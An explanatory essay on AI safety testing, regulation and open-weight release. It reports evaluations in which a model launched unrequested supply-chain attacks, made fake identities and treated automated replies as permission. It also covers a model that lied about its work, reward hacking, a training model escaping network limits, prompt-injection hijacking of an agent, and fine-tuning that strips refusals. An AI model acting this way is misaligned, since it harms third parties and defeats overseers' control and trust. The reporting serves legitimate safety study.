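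That result is old, and developers have since improved. More recently, Singapore's AI safety institute led a test with partners from several other governments, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The strength of the safeguards still varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the automated graders also varied, which makes the gap harder to measure, because a grader that misreads Telugu may pass an unsafe answer or fail a safe one.

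Crisis detection probably has the same weakness, and it depends even more on idiom, because people rarely express despair in the words used in a translated test set. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT referred people in the United States and Britain to named hotlines and everyone else to an international directory.

### People who never opened the app

A product can also harm people who don't use it, and they can't avoid that harm by closing the program. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X found that xAI's Grok would edit photographs of real women to undress them or put them in bikinis, then post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

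X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened investigations. Women whose pictures Grok had altered filed a proposed class action in California, where a federal judge later refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

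Most of the measures described so far would have made no difference, because the person typing the request could be a verified adult in good mental health who had just taken a break. Limiting the feature to subscribers tied requests to a payment method, but people who paid could continue. A model that won't make the edit protects the woman in the photograph, and so does a quick way to have an image removed that she can use without an account.

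A user can also harm people offline. In June 2025 OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for violating its rules on violent content. It did not tell the police because it judged that her conversations did not show an "imminent and credible" risk, its standard for doing so. She opened a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, a school district and others are suing OpenAI. In December a judge ruled that most of her conversations with ChatGPT must become public (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026).

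Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he regrets that nobody alerted the authorities. A lower standard for alerting police might have prompted a warning. It would also send police to many people who were angry, writing fiction or seeking help with violent thoughts, since hardly any people who write such things go on to kill. Closing the account without alerting police was a poor compromise, because OpenAI could no longer see her conversations until she returned under another account.

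### California, China and the European Union

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

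The law's weak point is that duties depend on whether an operator "knows" a user's age, so an operator that checks ages carefully takes on duties that a careless competitor may avoid. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship, so a homework tutor might fall outside it until a lonely pupil starts talking to it every night.

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft published in December 2025 was more demanding than SB 243. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companions, and a human to take over when a user explicitly threatened suicide. The last requirement directly addresses the gap in the Raine case, but it needs trained staff at all hours. As the deadline approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had moved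 to disable their customisable human-like agents, a step that removes the danger but also any comfort people got from the agents.

From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI-generated intimate images made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, addressing the problem that Grok had exposed (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The ban doesn't require companies to investigate their users. It will be harder to enforce against image generators that people run on their own computers.

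### Privacy, choice and missing evidence

Fitting safeguards to users requires collecting information about them. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Bernard and Hendrix add that the states accuse OpenAI of failing to check whether users are children and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A company can meet both demands, but only by collecting a little data for the age check and using it for nothing else.

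Adults also have a claim to be left alone. OpenAI said in its 2025 statement that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. This seems right as a default. An unexpected visit from armed officers can make a crisis worse, and people who fear one may stop confiding at all. Trusted Contact lets adults make the choice in advance, but it misses everyone who doesn't opt in.

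These drawbacks are hard to weigh because no one knows how much good the measures do. Published results mostly count what the model wrote, or how many answers fitted a guide, and don't follow people afterwards. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but a high number could mean good detection or many false alarms. Companies that introduce features gradually could compare users who have them with users who don't, for instance by asking volunteers weeks later whether they had contacted a friend or a doctor. A small study could not detect a difference in deaths, because they are too rare and too hard for a company to observe.

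The tutoring company has to choose its rule for emergencies without that evidence. It could ask for two contacts when a pupil signs up, a parent and someone at school, and show her what would lead it to message either one. A trained person could then contact the school if she had said she was afraid of her father. But a company with two programmers can't have that person on duty at ten past two in the morning. If nobody will be on duty then, it should tell families before they sign up, and put a crisis line's number where the pupil can find it without asking the tutor.

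## The case for testing that can stop a release

If the tutoring company doubts that its emergency procedure works, it can delay the launch until it has tested the procedure. The developer of the underlying model can also delay its release, with a much wider effect, because a model it holds back can't reach anyone's product. After release, control is spread across many parties. A host can still act, but often only after someone has done harm, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

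Testing before release is a last chance to protect people from a model only if a bad result can change the decision to release it. If a developer will put the model on sale on a set date whatever its testers find, the results may help customers choose and help engineers build a better successor, but they won't protect anyone from this model.

Models can cause harm before they are released, so testing even the week before release can be too late. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an internal test. Some company rules therefore require safeguards while a model is still in development.

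### From a threat to a decision

The process starts with a description of the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The deaths that led to lawsuits against OpenAI fall far below that threshold, and the company deals with such harms under other rules.

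Next, the developer sets capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

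Strong models have made it difficult to then measure what a model can do. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but a perfect score can't show how much more it could do, and it might have seen some of the flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

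AISI had a similar experience. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

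Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives AISI's reasons for caution about the result. No security staff were watching the network, AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, because the models might achieve more with better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper.

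OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, likewise treats a single measurement as a lower bound. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may act as if the model has crossed it. It did so with Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had not yet classed the model as Critical, but paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules.

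Testers usually measure capability with the safeguards off, because when the finished product refuses to help with an attack, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it. For example, two models might each refuse all of 1,000 harmful requests, but with the safeguards off, one completes 2 attack tasks out of 100 and the other completes 80. A new jailbreak would immediately make the second model dangerous but would make little difference to the first.

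The reverse mistake is to treat the figure of 80 as a description of the product, since it was measured without the refusals, classifiers and account checks. In a safeguard evaluation, testers have to restore these protections and measure how much effort it takes to get past them. A developer needs both results to estimate how much harm to expect, because that depends on how much the model could help an attacker and how often an attacker could get that help.

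Outside testers may repeat either kind of test or try something new. The developer then writes up the results, usually in a system card, a public document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### What a safety case adds to a list of scores

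A system card can report hundreds of results and still leave readers to work out whether they show that the product is safe. In a safety case, the developer has to state the claim, explain why the evidence supports it, and state the argument's assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three usual lines of argument: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

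The tutoring company could write a short safety case for its email tool, claiming that hidden text on a web page can't make the tutor send a pupil's marks to a stranger. Suppose its programmers plant hidden instructions in 500 pages and no email goes to the wrong person. That result alone is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, which is too high for children's records. The better evidence is that the server, not the model, fills in the address from the school's records. Writing the case also shows that it relies on the school keeping those records up to date, which the 500 tests didn't check.

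Developers of the most capable models have a harder time making a safety case. Astra plainly has dangerous cybersecurity abilities, so OpenAI has to rely on the safeguards and on the model's behaviour. One way to study behaviour is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra altered this reasoning on instruction in 60.9% of tests of a certain length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The more control a model has over its written reasoning, the weaker that reasoning is as evidence of safety.

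OpenAI has adopted safety cases since the Hugging Face break-in, but in September 2026 it called them "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. That doubt seems right, and it is a reason not to treat having a safety case as proof of much.

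### What three companies have promised

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all three at that time, but Anthropic has since changed its policy.

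| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) | In the 2025 version, levels for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, with cyber operations also under review |
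| Who decides | Company leadership, after internal advice and under a board committee's oversight | The company's own governance bodies | Company leadership, with an executive responsible for the policy |
| Whether a failed test binds | No release at High until the company judges the safeguards sufficient; at Critical, no further development until it has specified adequate standards | The policy has conditions for halting release and development | Since February 2026, no promise to pause if the company lacks a significant lead over competitors |

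None of the three gives an outsider the power to stop a release, and the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether it has failed.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much room that leaves. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and was still holding its largest planned run. Work on Astra that met the new security standards continued. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

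The threshold may have worked as intended, since OpenAI detected the danger, slowed down and added protection before going ahead. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when its new protections were good enough. Outsiders can check that it paused some work, but they have little basis for judging whether it resumed too soon.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the least careful companies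 set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

This argument has some merit, since a pause at Anthropic would have done nothing about Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak. But a promise to stop matters most in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, and the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise in that situation. Stelling and colleagues had already warned about companies that measure risk against their competitors, because all of them could lower their standards together and each could still truthfully say it was no worse than the others.

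### The attack that nobody requested

In Zero Energy, AISI told the models to break in and measured whether they could. In its best-known test of GPT-6 Astra, AISI instead gave the model a security task with a limited set of targets and watched whether it would attack anything else.

AISI was concerned about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, so the permitted route looked unpromising. The model could then attack an open-source project outside the assignment. AISI simulated everything the model touched, including the internet and the project's developers, and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

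Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI ran fewer times, never did. Astra created fake identities, won the reviewers' trust with harmless contributions, and then added the malicious code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes runs in which it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often sent a request for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

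When AISI clarified in its instructions that anything not on the list was out of scope, the attacks became much rarer, though Astra still occasionally completed one.

The 29.2% is not the rate at which customers should expect such attacks. The released product has the classifiers that AISI removed, most customers don't give their agents hacking assignments, and few give them a problem with a record of failures. Astra may also have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result, which could have raised or lowered the rate. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results.

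The test shows that Astra's restraint is unreliable in this sort of work, so the product depends on the safeguards around the model. That matters most for vetted security customers, who do the work where the problem appeared and may have looser filters. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

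OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement had Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, OpenAI also found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. All these figures can be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. But the announcement left out the unflattering outside results, which appeared only in the system card. (Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can compare the two documents.)

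AISI tested Astra before its release and reported the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing it. AISI could inform OpenAI's decision but had no power to block the release.

### A model that OpenAI did hold back

The same day, news broke that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

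The halt in training that same month was a separate matter. On 20 September, a model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The decision is the best recent evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch. It also came at an awkward time for OpenAI, because Anthropic had just released the strong Claude Opus 5.5. However, the 2025 framework doesn't set thresholds for dishonesty or exceeding instructions. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the company didn't ship the model because it wouldn't have been good for users.

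That makes it harder to know what OpenAI would do if safety and sales conflicted. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, but many would buy one that is dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also lost little by waiting. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model for further training, and it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

### Who checks the testers

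Government institutes have become the most important outside testers, but they depend on the companies for access. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI announced closer research cooperation with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and with Microsoft in May 2026. A company that dislikes the results can, in principle, offer less access next time.

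Outside testers with good access do find flaws that a company's own staff may miss. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI had received early access to learn how the system worked, but did this attack testing on the released version. The work was valuable because it helped fix a product people were already using, but it came too late to stop the release.

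Outside testers can also cause harm. In 2026 AISI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and open internet access, to find out what a model can do. OpenAI's account adds that the instructions named several forbidden systems but didn't spell out how the agents could use the internet. AISI disclosed the incident and has since tightened its security. But testers with dangerous models need containment as good as the developers', and someone other than the testers should inspect it.

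Private organisations also test models, usually after release. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is large enough to take seriously.

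The ranking was different for prompt injection. Attackers given 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A company choosing a model for its tutor would learn more from that comparison than from any developer's announcement. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, a relationship worth watching, though it evidently didn't protect Nvidia's model from a poor result.

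Other researchers grade the companies' policies instead of their models. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven policies scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say.

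These marks are for written commitments, which a company may ignore or exceed in practice. They also predate Anthropic's change of policy in 2026. It may be unfair to hold a young industry to standards that others developed over decades, but youth doesn't fully explain the low marks. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median.

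### Cost, delay and self-assessment

Serious testing is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models in training and internal use adds about 20% to the computing being monitored, and it has acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new requirements slow down releases.

But the delays so far have been short: two weeks in August, 11 days in September, and about seven weeks between the dropped model and its replacement. That doesn't seem excessive, given a schedule that would have released two flagship models in little more than a month. Delay does harm people the model would have helped, for instance by finding flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do. Giving trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, recovers some of that benefit without a general release.

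The more serious objection is that developers assess themselves. A developer that chooses the threat, threshold, test and pass mark can satisfy its own policy without being safe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could stop each company from choosing its own pass mark, but the companies would still be setting standards for themselves. California can already fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but that gives them a reason to keep the wording vague.

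Developers could improve testing with little effort by fixing the pass mark before the test. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend setting a level at which work must stop for one measurement, how often a model recognises that it is being tested. A developer could do the same for unrequested attacks by announcing, say, that it won't release a model that completes such an attack in more than 1% of simulated runs with the classifiers off. The developer might later find a good reason to release a model that scored 29.2%, but it would have to give that reason in public, and AISI could say whether it agreed.

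## Whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning and open release

The model a developer tests may differ from the one its customers end up using. The tutoring company could fine-tune its supplier's model on a few thousand of its own lessons, so that the tutor explains chemistry the way the company's teachers do. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which also store the effects of refusal training. If a later party can remove those effects, by accident or on purpose, the developer's good refusal scores are a less reliable guide to the finished product than they seem.

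The protection that remains after fine-tuning depends heavily on who holds the weights. When a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads examples and the altered model stays on the developer's servers, where classifiers and account checks can still catch some of the misuse that the model's weakened refusals no longer prevent. A company that downloads an open-weight model has only the safeguards trained into the weights and any it adds itself.

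### Harmless training that weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. The researchers fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst grade of harmful answer to 5.5% of the requests before fine-tuning and 31.8% afterwards. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues worried about a case much like the tutor, in which a company turns a model into a chatbot for high school students and trusts the original safety training too much.

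Those two models are obsolete, but the effect persists in newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the refusals of two small open models, though less than training on harmful examples did.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, partly because the data contains no examples of refusing. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely. In a set of maths lessons, every example answer is helpful, so nothing in the training preserves the model's refusals as the weights change.

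Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals much faster than its other abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models that had refused nearly every harmful request complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. In a parallel test, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A company that fine-tuned a model as a science tutor and tested only its science accuracy might therefore see a small dip and miss the much larger loss of refusals.

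Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests. A signal favouring refusal continued to build up through the layers, but a signal favouring compliance now built up earlier and grew stronger. Refusal depended mainly on the last few layers, which turn what the model has recognised into an answer. In part of the final layer, fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights as before, compared with 1.2 times for science knowledge.

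The damage is easy to repair, which fits this account. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the model's answer with a stock refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. Removing suspicious examples from the training data would probably not have prevented the damage, because examples chosen at random did about as much harm as those that conflicted most with the safety training.

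A builder can mix refusal examples into its own training data, but this may restore only part of the protection. When Qi and colleagues added between 250 and 1,000 of them to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. *RefusalGuard* proposes a fine-tuning method that protects the parts of the model responsible for refusing, and it preserved them much better with little loss in maths performance. Both methods require the builder to know about the problem. The tutoring company should at least repeat its safeguard tests after every round of fine-tuning, since its supplier's results no longer apply.

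### Insecure code and bad advice

A model whose refusals have weakened gives harmful answers to people who ask for them. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write code with security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then expressed a wish to harm people.

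Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained matching versions on secure code. They had the open models complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about what the writer would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure version wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

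GPT-4o showed the effect again, with a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. Only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Those two were among the largest models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, so the low overall count is weak evidence that a leading model would avoid the effect when fine-tuned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a decline in all four large models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5-397B.

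Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can have the same effect as fine-tuning it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 wrong answers in each of several fields, including health, law, maths and car maintenance. When someone asked the model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Training on matching sets of correct answers had no such effect. The researchers traced much of the change to an internal feature associated with toxic characters, as if the model had learned from the wrong answers what sort of character to play. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as badly, so the loss of refusals can't fully explain the change.

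The reported rates vary widely. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites earlier figures of roughly 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models that found well under 1%. The rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original 20% came from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting answers, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the choice of grader and cut-off changes the rate, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

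The risk looks manageable for an honest builder. In five of the seven affected runs on open models, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Wang and colleagues suppressed the effect of insecure code by training on 200 good examples. The tutoring company is unlikely to train on thousands of wrong answers unless it uses years of pupils' homework without checking the answers.

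### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

These remedies do not work against someone who wants to remove the safeguards. On a hosted model, that person still has to get past the developer's other protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how most of those protections stop working once anyone can download the weights.

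| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works unless a jailbreak or fine-tuning defeats it | Works in the original copy, but anyone can train it away |
| Filtered training data | Knowledge stays missing unless someone supplies it | The same, but anyone can try to train the knowledge back in |
| Classifiers | The developer or host runs them | Whoever runs the copy can switch them off |
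| Account checks and logs | The developer or host keeps them | None on a private copy |
| Correction or withdrawal | The developer can replace the model for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
| Limits on tools and data | The application builder sets them | The application builder sets them |

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate how developers lose the ability to withdraw a model once they release its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

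According to Casper and colleagues, altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Only one skilled team needs to alter a model and publish the result. After that, someone with no technical training can download it, though running the largest models takes more computing power than most people own.

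*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost its knowledge is little use to a criminal. All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack, and the best attack on each scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. Most of the models were small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, but brief tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

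Refusal training in an open model protects people who use the original version as its developer intended, and it probably stops some casual misuse. But the developer should assume that a determined attacker can get the model to do anything it is able to do.

### Trying to make safeguards permanent

Researchers have looked for safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. One they have tried is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model further so that it loses a dangerous ability. But the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which as few as ten examples, unrelated to the removed subject, were enough. This is probably because unlearning often hides knowledge instead of erasing it, so a small change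 to the model can expose it again.

Other methods try to make the weights resist harmful training. Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best lasted only several hundred steps when other people attacked them. A defence can look strong because its developers tested it against the attacks they had designed it to resist.

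Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences, and none withstood their full-strength attacks. One, Booster, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack. Another, TAR, made a model somewhat harder to corrupt but lowered its score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack, so few builders would choose it over the undefended model, which is free.

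Filtering the training data has held up better, as *Deep Ignorance* showed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a leading method for open models. But Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also constructs mathematical cases in which a model holds no information about the excluded data, yet a single step of fine-tuning restores the corresponding ability. How quickly a model relearns something depends on how its weights respond to training as well as on the information it already holds. A developer therefore has to attack its own filtered model to find out how long the protection lasts.

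Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### How long access controls keep a capability scarce

The head start that access controls give defenders lasts only until someone publishes an equally capable open model. Estimates of how long that takes differ partly because they cover different periods and draw on different evidence. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models took 5 to 22 months to match closed ones on benchmarks. The AI Security Institute later estimated 4 to 8 months, and the Singapore Consensus puts the lag at several months.

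These figures don't directly measure how long a particular dangerous skill stays out of reach, but they allow a rough calculation. Anthropic began restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the institute's range held for that model's skill at finding software flaws, an open model would match it between August and December that year, and a hospital that needed a year to replace its old systems would still be exposed.

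Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use it for attack as well as defence. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each stage gave the company a chance to find a problem and stop the release. Once the weights were public, anybody could run the model without the controls that had seemed necessary earlier.

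Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.AI and of the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommend that developers apply stricter capability thresholds to open models than to hosted ones. A hosted model can have a dangerous ability and still be acceptable if the protections around it are good. For an open model, they would judge the worst version that a well-equipped team could make from the weights, and suspend the release if that version crosses a red line. The recommendation is somewhat more credible because Z.AI's business is built on open models, but it also leaves the company to judge its own releases.

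### The case for publishing anyway

Defenders of open release can accept most of this evidence and still think publishing is usually right. With closed models, the public has to take a great deal on trust. Outside researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal workings, check the developer's claims and attack the model as a real adversary would. The publication of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Much of what is known about how fine-tuning damages refusals also comes from open models.

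Open models give their users local control. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect. A security team can adapt one to its own network and keep using it if a supplier changes its terms. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a team with a downloaded model would have kept working. Open weights also let smaller companies and poorer countries build on strong models, so a few firms and governments have less power to decide who may use them.

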